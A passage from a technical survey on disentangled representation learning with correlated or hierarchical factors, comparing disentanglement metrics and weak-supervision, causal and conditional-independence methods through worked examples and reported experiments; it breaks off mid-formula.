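Almudévar and Ortega then reduce the four conditions to two. A latent is minimal if everything it records about the image concerns its own factor, so that $I(Z_j;X \mid Y_i)=0$. It is sufficient if it records everything the image shows about that factor, so that $I(Y_i;X \mid Z_j)=0$. They prove that minimality implies the first two conditions and that sufficiency is equivalent to the last two. Minimality is stricter than the conditions it replaces. For example, a latent could record its own factor and the exclusive-or of another factor and a nuisance, both fair coin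 tosses. It would reveal nothing about the other factor alone or the nuisance alone, but it would not be minimal.

For $m$ latents and $n$ factors, the scores are

$$\text{minimality}=\frac1m\sum_{j}\max_i\frac{I(Z_j;Y_i)}{I(Z_j;X)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\max_j\frac{I(Y_i;Z_j)}{I(Y_i;X)}$$

The correct representation of the bird images gets 1 on both scores. Leaving out "robin" lowers sufficiency to 0.69. Merging the factors leaves sufficiency at 1 but lowers minimality to 0.67, because "bird" accounts for only 1 of the merged latent's 1.5 bits, so one needs both scores. Neither score falls when two latents copy the same factor, because neither includes the gap.

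The main test uses four factors with five values each and representations built by hand, so the right answer is known. One setting, $\delta$, controls how much each factor depends on its own random number instead of the other factors' numbers. Another, $\alpha$, controls how closely each latent follows its own factor. At $\alpha = 1$, every latent is a one-to-one function of its factor, so a good score should be 1 for any $\delta$.

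Only minimality and sufficiency met both this requirement and a second one discussed below. The FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP and modularity never reached their maximum when dependence was strongest. MIG, SAP and the two DCI scores that Almudévar and Ortega tested (disentanglement and completeness) fell short of 1 even for a perfect representation of independent factors. Completeness measures whether one latent captures the whole factor. The strongest dependence, $\delta = 1/4$, is an extreme case, though, because all four factors are then the same average of the four random numbers, and every latent is equally informative about every factor. MIG, SAP and modularity must therefore be zero, and it hardly makes sense to ask which latent belongs to which factor.

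Almudévar and Ortega also scored 36 trained encoders on each of three image datasets, adding dependence between the factors only at evaluation. They compared the scores with the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each factor from a single latent after training on 1,000 examples. Sufficiency tracked this accuracy at every level of dependence, while the other scores tracked it much less well as dependence grew. This is only modest support for sufficiency, which itself measures how well one latent predicts a factor. Minimality similarly tracked a measure of whether latents stay the same when other factors change. Most other scores had weak or negative correlations with that measure.

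### Should the score change when the data change?

Almudévar and Ortega's second requirement, that a mixed latent should score higher as the factors become more dependent, is more debatable. If a "shape" latent also picks up colour, and nearly all bananas are yellow, most of what it records is still about shape. They therefore consider it a flaw that DCI scores barely changed with $\delta$.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, require that the correlation between factors should not affect a fixed encoder's score. They test this with fixed encoders and artificial factors. Their main example is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches latents to factors one-to-one and averages the strength of the correlations. Take a latent that adds half of foot length to height. Its correlation with height is 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.98 if their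 correlation is 0.8, although the encoder mixes them in the same way. Joshi and colleagues derive that a mixed encoder's MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors does.

One exception to this result is the sum-and-difference code, which a VAE is likely to prefer. The difference cancels what height and foot length share, and the code's MCC falls from 0.71 for independent factors to 0.63 at a correlation of 0.8.

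The two requirements are for different uses. A rising score is appropriate for someone who wants to know how much a latent reveals about a factor in one particular population. Someone who wants to change one factor without changing another, or to compare models trained on different data, needs a score that depends only on the encoder. DCI's stability makes it better suited to these uses than minimality, which rises.

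Joshi and colleagues also found that DCI's score for a perfect representation dipped when one factor was a function of another, because the predictor could use either latent. The dip shrank as the number of factors rose from 5 to 20, but it did not vanish, and more data did not remove it. Many hierarchies contain this kind of functional dependence. For example, a city's country determines its continent. The experiments did not cover discrete factors, however, so they do not show how large the dip would be for categories like these.

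### Looking for a match in both directions

Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed a score called $R^4$, short for "right-representation $R^2$", where $R^2$ is the share of a variable's variance that a prediction explains. For every pair of a factor and a latent, they train one model to predict the latent from the factor and another to predict the factor from the latent. They take the geometric mean of the two $R^2$ values, treating negative values as zero:

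$$R^4=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_j\sqrt{R^2(v_k\to z_j)\,R^2(z_j\to v_k)}$$

Ross and Doshi-Velez score each factor by its best match. They choose not to subtract the second-best match, because doing so would assume that the factors are independent. They also predict in both directions, from latents to factors and from factors to latents, which detects latents that merge factors. In the bird example, you can tell from the three-valued latent whether there is a bird, but knowing that there is a bird isn't enough to tell you the latent's value.

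For discrete variables, the $R^4$ score replaces $R^2$ with accuracy, which makes it lenient. If a model leaves out "robin", the "bird" latent and the "robin" factor still predict each other with 75% accuracy, so the model gets an $R^4$ of 0.875 despite missing one of the two factors.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested six scores on two hierarchical datasets, using a model whose encoder was supervised to match the true factors, so any sound score should be close to 1. Only $R^4$ and a conditional version of it were consistently near 1, though DCI came close. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest that DCI could behave much like $R^4$ if its predictor used as few latents as possible. This is consistent with the difference between boosted trees and random forests in the bird example.

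This is a real defence of published DCI results on dependent factors, but the check can only reveal a score that is too low for a correct model, not one that is too high for a wrong model. An average over all factors can also hide a single entangled pair, so Träuble and colleagues add a score for individual pairs.

### Scoring on independent data

Another defence is to keep the scores and change the test data. Whether a latent follows one factor depends on the encoder, so one can train the encoder on dependent factors and score it on images where the factors are independent. Chen and colleagues support this view, arguing that disentanglement still makes sense for dependent data if the factors could act independently and only the sampling is biased.

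If researchers have a program that draws the images, they can ask it for every combination equally often. Otherwise they can reweight the images they have. An image with factor values $a$ and $b$ gets the weight

$$w(a,b)=\frac{p(a)\,p(b)}{p(a,b)}$$

Testing on independent data works well when the parent influences the child but every combination occurs. For example, the residual code stores height in one latent and the part of foot length that height does not predict in another. On the original data, this residual latent is independent of height, so it gets a perfect modularity score. On independent data, it has a correlation of 0.78 with foot length and −0.62 with height, which shows that it mixes the two factors.

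Rare combinations make reweighting unreliable. If height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8, an image of a person whose height is one standard deviation above average and whose foot length is one standard deviation below average gets a weight of about 33. A few such images can dominate the score. The encoder may also behave differently on combinations it rarely saw in training. In one of Träuble and colleagues' models, however, the encoder handled them well, and the model could reconstruct images of combinations that had zero probability in the training data.

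With strict gating, $p(a,b)$ is zero for some combinations, so reweighting cannot supply them. Label errors can even make reweighting harmful. If one bird image in a thousand were wrongly labelled "robin" but not "bird", reweighting would count each such image about 125 times, and these mistakes would make up an eighth of the test data. Reweighting also fails for aggregation, because no image can have two dark halves and a bright average.

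A gated hierarchy still allows partial resampling, which can make phase independent of position within the images of moons and position independent of shape across the whole dataset. Only the dependence between a parent and its own child must remain. Partial resampling is enough to test whether unrelated factors have mixed, but it cannot separate the "robin" latent from the "bird" latent.

### What to do with an absent child

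A score also needs a rule for images in which the child does not exist. The simplest rule is to record the absent child as zero. Ross and Doshi-Velez point out that zero is an arbitrary choice and affects $R^2$. It can also inflate the score, because a factor and a latent that are both zero in most images already match in those images. In one of their models of Spaceshapes, the match for a ship's jet length was 0.98 with the zeros included and 0.89 without them.

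The conditional $R^4$ therefore compares a factor and a latent only in images where both are active. It also doesn't depend on whether a model has merged several children into one latent or given each shape its own copy of a factor. Switching to this metric raised that model's overall score from 0.79 to 0.89, mainly because the model had given each shape its own latents for position. A β-TCVAE's score rose from 0.47 to 0.69 because one latent encoded both the phase of moons and the sharpness of stars. Someone who expects each latent to have one fixed meaning might not want to give these arrangements full marks.

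Leaving images out also reduces the sample, and a child deep in a hierarchy may be present in only a few images. Scores can be badly inflated when there are many latents and few samples. Joshi and colleagues obtained an MCC of 0.83 from pure noise with half as many latents as samples.

For yes-or-no concepts, leaving out images where the parent concept is absent can hide the main fault. Among birds, the "kind" latent of the noise-filled code matches "robin" exactly, so a score computed only on birds would not count the false alarms in images without a bird, where "kind" is on at random. The score should include those images because "robin" has a correct value there, namely no. It should leave out a latent's value for phase on stars, which is meaningless because a star has no phase.

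## Experiments on correlated data and repair by weak supervision

The argument against independence applies to the optimum of an objective, which a trained network may never reach, so only experiments can show how much dependence matters in practice. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on data in which they controlled how strongly two factors were correlated. They trained 2,880 of these on single unlabelled images with the usual independence-based methods and the other 1,380 on pairs of images.

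### Inducing a correlation

Träuble and colleagues started from full grids of images and chose two factors to correlate. In 3D Shapes these were the object's size and the viewing angle, and in two further versions the object's colour with its size or with the angle. In dSprites they were rotation and horizontal position. In MPI3D, a set of real images of a robot arm, they were the arm's two degrees of freedom. With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the sampling rule was

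$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Images near the diagonal, where both factors are low or both are high, are common, and the rest are rare. A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. The experiments used $\sigma$ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, plus a version without correlation. For evenly spread factors, $\sigma = 0.2$ gives a correlation coefficient of roughly 0.8, and $\sigma = 0.7$ gives less than 0.2. Every combination is possible, but at $\sigma = 0.2$ the far corners are about 270,000 times less likely than a point on the diagonal.

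For each dataset and strength, they trained six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty settings and five random seeds, which makes 180 models. They then scored how entangled each pair of factors was:

1. Boosted trees learn to predict each factor from the latents, as for DCI, and record how important each latent was.
2. Each factor has a link to each latent, and the importance is the strength of the link.
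3. The program deletes all links weaker than some threshold, and repeats this for many thresholds.
4. The score of a pair is the highest threshold at which the remaining links still connect the two factors through shared latents.

For example, if one latent has an importance of 0.5 for size and 0.4 for angle, and no other latent has an importance above 0.4 for both, the pair scores 0.4. In a perfect code, no latent matters for both, so the score is zero.

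### What the unsupervised models learned

The table gives the average score of the correlated pair at each correlation strength and the typical score of the other pairs in the same models.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| 3D Shapes: colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
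| 3D Shapes: colour and angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.09–0.10 |
| dSprites: rotation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two degrees of freedom | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

On 3D Shapes, size and angle are much harder to separate when they are correlated. The correlation is clearly the cause, because they were no harder to separate than other pairs when they were independent. Most of the effect is gone at the weaker correlation of $\sigma = 0.7$. The usual methods can therefore handle a weak correlation, even though the correct code is no longer optimal.

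The models also failed in the way the Gaussian example predicts. Träuble and colleagues took the model with the best DCI score among the 180 trained on strongly correlated size and angle, and varied one latent at a time. Two of the latents formed the sum-and-difference code. One changed size and angle together, along the diagonal. The other changed them in opposite directions, across the diagonal, and mostly stayed within the narrow range that the training data covered.

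Without correlation, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalise total correlation directly, separated size and angle best, with average scores of 0.03 and 0.05. With correlation at $\sigma = 0.2$, they had the worst scores, 0.48 and 0.41, while β-VAE went from 0.08 to 0.38 and AnnealedVAE from 0.11 to 0.32. The comparison is rough because the penalty settings of different methods are not equivalent, but the results are what one would expect if penalising total correlation helps with independent factors and hurts with dependent ones.

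The effect was much weaker on dSprites and MPI3D. On MPI3D, the models were already poorly disentangled without any correlation. A version of the score based on mutual information was 0.49 for the two degrees of freedom, against 0.25 for other pairs, and a strong correlation raised it only to 0.54. On dSprites, this version rose from 0.14 to 0.34, which looks like a stronger effect than the one in the table. However, mutual information also rises for correct latents if the test images are correlated, so the importance-based scores in the table are safer to rely on.

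*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) tested a method that has no independence penalty and instead looks for factors that the model can recombine with valid results. With one to three correlated pairs of factors in 3D Shapes, its DCI score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the score is an average over all factors. In Träuble and colleagues' study, such averages showed no clear trend even when the correlated pair was badly entangled.

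### Unseen combinations and a correction with 100 labels

The entangled models still encoded size and angle. The same 3D Shapes model could reconstruct combinations that were nearly absent from its training data, such as a large object at a small angle. When Träuble and colleagues plotted its two mixed latents against each other, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a slanted grid, and images of the rare combinations extended the grid in the right directions. Models trained with correlated colours behaved similarly, although colours have no natural order.

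If the grid is only slanted, a few labels should be enough to straighten it. Träuble and colleagues used labels to find the two latents that matter most for the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from these latents to the factors, and replaced the latents with the regression's predictions. With 100 labels, about 0.02% of the dataset, the pair's average score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell to 0.15. At $\sigma = 0.4$, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the other pairs.

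The linear correction fails when the mixture involves more than two latents, or when a factor such as colour has no order that a line could fit. In these cases, a small neural network trained with 1,000 labels lowered the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. The labels came from images in which the two factors were independent, and nobody can collect such images under strict gating.

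Hierarchies were not part of this experiment, but the bird images suggest what would happen. In the noise-filled code, where "kind" is on for robins, off for other birds and random without a bird, the best linear prediction of "robin" is

$$\tfrac12\,\text{bird} + \tfrac12\,\text{kind} - \tfrac14$$

The linear prediction of "robin" is 0.75 for a robin and at most 0.25 for anything else. Used as a latent, it still rises when any kind of bird appears, but a cut-off at 0.5 would make it exact. In the exclusive-or code, where "bird" is true when exactly one of two bits is on, the best linear prediction of "bird" is a constant, so the correction does not help. A nonlinear classifier could learn either rule from a few labels, since two bits have only four combinations. Labels can therefore repair gated factors in principle, if someone can name the factors and the model represents them separately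 from everything else.

### How pairs of images help

Pairs require less knowledge than labels. Two neighbouring frames of a video of a robot arm usually show the same scene with one or two joints moved, and nobody has to name the joints. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, built a method called Ada-GVAE on this idea. For each pair of images $x_1$ and $x_2$, it works as follows:

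1. The encoder returns a distribution over every latent for both images.
2. For each latent $i$, the program computes the divergence $\delta_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_i \mid x_1)\,\|\,q(z_i \mid x_2))$, which is small if the latent barely differs between the images.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest $\delta_i$, and treats latents below the threshold as shared.
4. For each shared latent, it replaces the two distributions with one that has their average mean and average variance.
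5. The decoder reconstructs both images, and training continues with the β-VAE objective.

A shared latent can store only one value for the pair, so the remaining latents must encode whatever differs between the images.

Such pairs can distinguish between codes that fit single images equally well. For example, two people may both be one standard deviation above average in height, while the first has a foot length one standard deviation above average and the second has an average foot length. From the first person to the second, only the "foot length" latent changes in the correct code. In the sum-and-difference code, the sum falls from 1.05 to 0.53 and the difference rises from 0 to 1.58. A rule that only one latent may change therefore excludes this code, although it fits single images perfectly.

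Locatello and colleagues prove that pairs identify every factor up to reordering and one-to-one rescaling. The proof first shows that, for pairs that share a given set of factors, the model must encode the shared and changed factors in separate latents. It then compares different shared sets. If some pairs share size and colour and others share size and shape, only size is in both sets, so one latent must encode size alone. The theorem requires such an overlap for every factor. It also assumes that the factors are continuous and independent, that the image determines them, and that the number of changed factors is fixed and known.

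The experiments compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 unsupervised ones. On dSprites, Ada-GVAE had a median DCI score of 48%, against 30% for the best unsupervised method. On a set of car images the scores were 54% and 28%, but on SmallNORB, another standard image set, they were nearly equal, at 34% and 33%. Better disentangled models also tended to have lower reconstruction error on pairs, which made good models easier to recognise without labels. The method worked best when few factors changed between the two images in a pair. It also usually worked best with $\beta = 1$, so a stronger penalty seldom helped once pairs were available.

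### Pairs from correlated data

That theorem assumes independent factors, so Träuble and colleagues tested whether Ada-GVAE also works when factors are correlated. They trained 360 models on the three correlated versions of 3D Shapes, using pairs of images that differed in one randomly chosen factor. When this was one of the two correlated factors, they drew its new value from the distribution conditional on the other, so both images followed the correlation and the change was usually very small.

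The models often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation was, and their latents lined up with size and angle. They had the same kind of factorised prior as the unsupervised models. This prior still made the correct code suboptimal for single images, as Proposition 1 states, but the constraint from the pairs outweighed that effect.

Another 1,020 models learned from pairs that imitated an intervention, in which someone sets a factor by hand. In 720 of them, the correlation came from an unseen common cause, so the changed factor could take any value. In the other 300, one factor influenced the other. The effect could change only to values consistent with the cause, but the cause could change to any value while the effect stayed fixed. Disentanglement was again much better than without pairs, even at $\sigma = 0.1$.

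The experiment with cause and effect comes closest to a parent and its child, but its pairs held the effect fixed when the cause changed. Most natural pairs don't do this, so the experiment leaves out what makes hierarchies difficult, which is that the child changes with its parent.

### When the child follows its parent

Suppose that height influences foot length, and that a person's height falls from one standard deviation above average to the average while the part of foot length that height does not explain stays the same. Foot length then falls too, so both latents change in the correct code, which stores height and foot length. The residual code stores height and the unexplained part of foot length, so only its height latent changes. A method that favours few changes would therefore select the residual code, which has no latent for the child factor, foot length.

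Pairs in which height changes but foot length does not would favour the correct code instead, because the residual has to change to compensate. Pairs in which only foot length changes fit both codes. So whether pairs help recover a parent and its child depends on what happens to the child when the parent changes.

Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, show how to recover the factors even when child factors depend on their parents. They use pairs of observations of a system before and after an unknown intervention. The intervention replaces the value of at most one factor and preserves the noise terms of all the others, so the factor's descendants can change only through their usual causal mechanisms. They prove that such pairs identify the causal graph and the factors, the latter up to reordering and one-to-one rescaling. This result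 includes independent factors as a special case.

The proof requires perfect interventions, in which a factor's new value does not depend on its parents. After a perfect intervention on foot length, the new foot length is independent of height, but the new residual is not, because it is still calculated by subtracting a multiple of height. This difference lets a model distinguish foot length from its residual. Brehmer and colleagues use it in a VAE whose latents are the noise terms and which learns a function from them to the factors. On simple simulated images, including some of a robot arm that operates connected light switches, the model recovered both the factors and the graph.

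The theorem requires every factor to be a real number and the target of some interventions. A factor's noise term must also be recoverable from the factor's value and those of its parents. A phase factor that exists only for moons violates this last condition. "Bird" and "robin" also lack a perfect intervention on the child, because an image that shows a robin must also show a bird.

Less is known about interventions that leave the influence of a factor's parents in place. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) describes earlier work on pairs produced by such interventions. That work identified only the factors that stay constant and do not descend from the changed one. In a hierarchy, changes to a low-level child would then help to recover its ancestors, but a change at the top would not help to recover any of the factors below it.

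### Pairs and groups in a gated hierarchy

Yes-or-no concepts do allow pairs of images that differ in a single factor. An image of a robin and an image of a non-robin bird differ only in "robin", while an image of a non-robin bird and an image without a bird differ only in "bird". An image of a robin and an image without a bird differ in both. For each pair, the table counts the latents that change under the three two-bit codes that fit the bird images perfectly.

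| Pair | "Bird" and "robin" | "Bird" and "other bird" | "Robin" and "other bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, other bird | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other bird, no bird | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Robin, no bird | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each code has one kind of pair in which both latents change. If the data contain only the first two kinds of pair, the rule that one latent changes at a time selects "bird" and "robin". But a video would mostly supply the last two kinds, because birds enter and leave the picture and do not change species. The same rule then selects "robin" and "other bird", and no latent represents the parent, "bird". Getting the hierarchy from pairs therefore requires choosing them with the hierarchy in mind. This conclusion comes from a calculation about three codes, and none of the experiments above tested it.

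Other kinds of hierarchy restrict the pairs differently. In Spaceshapes, turning a moon into a star removes the phase and adds a sharpness, so shape never changes alone. Phase can still change between two moons, and such pairs show that the "shape" latent should stay constant. But no pair can share a phase without sharing a shape, so nothing stops a model from reusing the "phase" latent for the sharpness of stars. Ross and Doshi-Velez argue that this reuse does little harm. Aggregation is a bigger problem for pairs. If only one half of a picture gets brighter, the average changes too, and keeping the average fixed requires a change in both halves, so any two pictures that differ in these factors differ in at least two of them.

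Groups of images can replace pairs. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) compares ordinary data with a group in which one factor has a fixed value, and requires some latent to be constant throughout the group. The group can come from an experiment or from selecting existing images with, say, the same background colour. If the decoder is a polynomial, each latent must be a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant. When all the other factors vary freely within the group, their weights in the constant latent must be zero, so that latent depends only on the fixed factor. Among people with the same foot length, for example, the "sum" latent still varies with height, so it does not meet the requirement.

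Ahuja and colleagues make no assumption about how the factors depend on one another, so their approach suits hierarchies in which parents influence their children. They do assume that the remaining factors can vary in every direction, and gating violates this. In a group of robins, for example, both latents are constant. In a group of birds only the "bird" latent is constant, and in a group of images without robins only "robin" is. Together, these last two groups would single out the correct code among the three in the table. This is again an inference, because the theorem does not cover yes-or-no factors, but it suggests that the useful groups are those defined by the presence of a parent or the absence of a child.

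### An observed variable that accounts for the dependence

Side information about each image can also help. Simon and colleagues describe it as a natural way to restore identifiability when factors are dependent. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, worked out the most influential version, the identifiable VAE or iVAE. It uses an additional observed variable $u$, such as a time index or a class label, and replaces the factorised prior with one that factorises only once $u$ is known:

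$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid u)$$

The latents may then be dependent over the whole dataset, as long as $u$ accounts for all of the dependence. For example, if height and foot length are related only because both increase with age, $u$ could be the age group.

Comparing groups can expose a wrong code because a mixture of the latents that is independent in one group may be correlated in another. Suppose two Gaussian latents have variances of 1 and 1 in one group, and 1 and 4 in another. Rotating them by 45 degrees leaves them independent in the first group but gives them a correlation of 0.6 or −0.6 in the second, depending on the direction of rotation. If only the means differ between groups, the rotated latents stay independent in every group and can't be distinguished from the original ones, as Khemakhem and colleagues prove.

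For $n$ latents whose distributions given $u$ have $k$ adjustable parameters each, their theorem requires at least $nk + 1$ groups (values of $u$) with sufficiently different effects. For two Gaussian latents whose means and variances both vary, that is five groups. In a simulation with five latents and 40 groups, the iVAE's latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed. The guarantee assumes ideal conditions, which *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists as unlimited data and model flexibility, an encoder that can represent the true distribution of the latents, and an optimiser that finds the global optimum.

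This remedy fits common causes better than hierarchies. If height influences foot length directly, the two stay dependent within every age group, and only conditioning on height itself is certain to remove the dependence. The parent's label could serve as $u$, leaving only the children to be learned, but a yes-or-no parent has only two values, too few for even one Gaussian child whose mean and variance both vary. A parent with many values, such as species, would work better, as long as its children always exist and are independent of one another given the species. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew an earlier claim that their proof covers discrete observations.

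### Labels that are themselves correlated

Even when labels for every factor are available, a method can still go wrong by enforcing independence. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, calculate the resulting loss for linear transformations of an existing representation. They compare latents that may depend on each other freely, latents that must be uncorrelated with each other, and latents that must each be uncorrelated with every label except their own. They prove that the total correlation coefficient between latents and their own labels is highest when the latents may depend on each other freely and lowest when each must be uncorrelated with the other labels.

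For height and foot length with a correlation of 0.8, the best unconstrained latents are the labels themselves. The best uncorrelated latents correlate at 0.89 with their labels. Under the strictest constraint, each latent may keep only the part of its factor that the other factor does not predict, which lowers the correlation with the labels to 0.6. These latents are still dependent, with a correlation of −0.8 between them. Łazęcka and Szczurek found the same ordering when they aligned the representations of three pretrained image models with labels for 20 kinds of animal. Those classes exclude one another, so the labels were dependent but did not form a hierarchy.

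Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, study what is in effect a two-level hierarchy in which only the parent has labels. In one dataset, coloured digits are labelled even or odd, and the digit itself is the hidden child. In another, dogs are labelled as working dogs or pets, and the breed is hidden. Hu and Chen aim to predict the label reliably even when its relation to colour or background changes.

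A method that makes the representations of label and colour independent among images with the same label loses information about the hidden child if that child is correlated with colour. Suppose the label is parity, the hidden child is the digit, and among even digits most 4s are green and most 8s are red. A representation that distinguishes 4 from 8 then carries information about colour, so the method has to discard the distinction. This also makes parity harder to predict, since parity depends on the digit.

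Hu and Chen therefore cluster the images under each label, treat the clusters as the missing child labels, and enforce independence only within each cluster. They tested the models on images in which the training correlations were reversed:

| Method | Even or odd digit | Working dog or pet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 79.2% | 55.6% |
| Independence over the whole dataset | 56.9% | 52.3% |
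| Independence given the parent label | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| Independence given discovered clusters | 85.2% | 68.3% |

On digits, either form of independence that ignores the hidden child is far worse than no independence constraint. The clusters have to be good, because if one cluster mixes several children, the constraint erases the difference between them and leaves even less information for the next round of clustering. When Hu and Chen simply alternated between clustering and training, accuracy on digits was only 76.5%, even though they had supplied the true number of clusters. Their full method avoids this problem by learning to reweight the examples within each cluster and using the weights to decide which clusters to split. The test measures how well the model predicts the parent, so it does not show whether each hidden child has its own latent.

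## Replacing full independence with a weaker condition

An independence objective penalizes the correct code for all dependence between its latents, including dependence that comes from the factors themselves. A better condition would accept the correct code even when the factors are dependent, and still reject entangled codes. Researchers have proposed three such conditions: the latents should be independent once a factor is known, every combination of latent values should be possible, or each factor should affect the data in its own way.

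### Independence once a factor is known

Funke and colleagues start from labelled data. Each factor $s_k$ gets its own group of latents $z_k$ (possibly just one), and a simple predictor has to recover the factor from that group. They compare three objectives:

- the prediction loss alone;
- the prediction loss plus $I(z_1;\dots;z_K)$, which penalises any dependence between the groups;
- the prediction loss plus $I(z_k; z_{-k} \mid s_k)$ for every $k$, where $z_{-k}$ stands for all the other groups.

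The last objective allows a "height" latent to carry information about foot length, as it must if the two are correlated. But among people of the same height, a clean "height" latent gives no further information about the "foot length" latent. The condition must hold for each factor, which rules out the residual code, which stores height and the part of foot length that height does not predict. This code meets the condition for height, because its "height" latent is constant among people of the same height. It fails for foot length, because taller people have smaller residuals than shorter people with the same foot length. The sum-and-difference code also fails.

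The main example is a regression with two Gaussian factors, which we can call height and foot length. The input is a noisy measurement of each. The factors have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data and 0 in the test data.

| Objective | Estimate of height | Variance explained in training | Variance explained in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.81 × measured height + 0.14 × measured foot length | 91.9% | 87.6% |
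| With independence penalty | 1.07 × measured height − 0.46 × measured foot length | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| With conditional penalty | a multiple of measured height | 90.9% | 90.9% |

A model trained with the plain loss uses foot length to correct for noise in the height measurement, which helps only while the two factors stay correlated. The independence penalty forces the model to subtract foot length, which makes its estimates worse even on the training data. With the conditional penalty, each estimate depends only on its own measurement. If the noise has a tenth of the factors' variance, the unexplained share is then $0.1/1.1 \approx 9.1\%$ at any correlation. (Funke and colleagues print a hundredth, but only a tenth reproduces their figures.) While the correlation holds, the conditional penalty leaves one percentage point more unexplained than the plain loss. Without noise, the penalty would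 be unnecessary here because training with the plain loss would give the same solution.

For images, the method trains a discriminator as FactorVAE does, but shuffles latents only among images that share a label value. This requires labels with a limited number of values, and the amount of computation grows with the number of labels and values. Funke and colleagues used ordinary encoders, because a VAE's own objective would have pushed the latents towards full independence.

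They tested the method on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, sampled so that being male and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the share of wrong predictions in each group:

| Objective | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| With independence penalty | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
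| With conditional penalty | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

If the four groups count equally, the average error is about 23% for the plain loss, 22% with the independence penalty and 16% with the conditional penalty. The independence penalty reduces error on the rare groups but greatly increases it on the common ones. In a version with one latent per factor, DCI disentanglement on uncorrelated test images was 0.46, 0.60 and 0.81 respectively. The conditional penalty also did best when only 5% of the labels were available, and was the most robust on pairs of partly hidden digits whose correlation changed between training and testing.

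These experiments include every combination of factors, so they do not cover gating, but the condition allows for it. In the correct code for the bird images, "bird" is constant once we know whether there is a bird, and "robin" is constant once we know whether there is a robin. A constant is independent of everything, so the code passes. The noise-filled code, which replaces "robin" with a "kind" latent that is random when there is no bird, fails. Among images without a robin, its two latents take three of the four possible combinations equally often, so they have about 0.25 bits of mutual information. Averaged over all images, that is 0.19 bits.

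However, the condition can make latents less accurate when the images are unclear. Suppose that a red patch is visible in 90% of robin images and 10% of all others, whether or not they show a bird, and that a bird's outline is always visible. A "robin" latent that requires both a red patch and an outline is wrong for 5% of images. But among images without a robin, this latent is on only for birds, so it depends on the "bird" latent and is penalized. A latent that responds to the red patch alone avoids the penalty but is wrong for 10% of images.

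The penalty removes useful evidence, since every robin will still be a bird in the next dataset. Funke and colleagues say their approach requires knowing in advance which correlations to ignore. They chose gender and smiling because neither causes the other. But a model should often use the relation between a parent factor and its child.

### When the conditioning variable is hidden

The choice of conditioning variable also matters. Hu and Chen showed with digits and dog breeds that conditioning on a parent's label can erase an unlabelled child that is correlated with something else, so they condition on clusters instead. The clusters don't have to match the children exactly. Merging breeds into one cluster can force the model to lose information, but splitting one breed across several clusters does not.

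Their method also helped on data where nobody had constructed the hidden children. On UCI-HAR, a set of motion recordings, the task was to recognise the activities of people absent from the training data. The method reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for conditioning on the activity label and 71.2% for ordinary training. This supports conditioning on finer groups, though the clusters in such data need not correspond to factors a person would name.

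### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Without labels, one can relax independence by looking only at the support, the set of combinations that can occur. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, require that

$$\mathcal{S}(z) = \mathcal{S}(z_1) \times \mathcal{S}(z_2) \times \cdots \times \mathcal{S}(z_k)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ denotes the support. Any value of one latent must be able to occur with any value of the others, however rarely. Dependent latents can meet this condition. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible.

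Wang and Jordan had derived the same condition from causality in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*. If no feature causes another, and their common causes make some values unlikely but never impossible, the features can occur in every combination. A scatter plot of two such continuous features fills a rectangle. The derivation does not apply to a hierarchy in which parents cause their children, so it gives no reason to expect a rectangle there.

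Roth and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty as follows:

1. The encoder computes the latents of a batch of images.
2. For a pair of latents, the program forms every combination of one image's value for the first and any image's value for the second.
3. For each combination, it finds the distance to the nearest pair of values that an actual image has.
4. The largest of these distances is the penalty for that pair of latents, and the program adds up the penalties over pairs.

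In symbols, with $Z_i$ for the batch's values of latent $i$ and $Z_{ij}$ for its actual pairs of values, the penalty is

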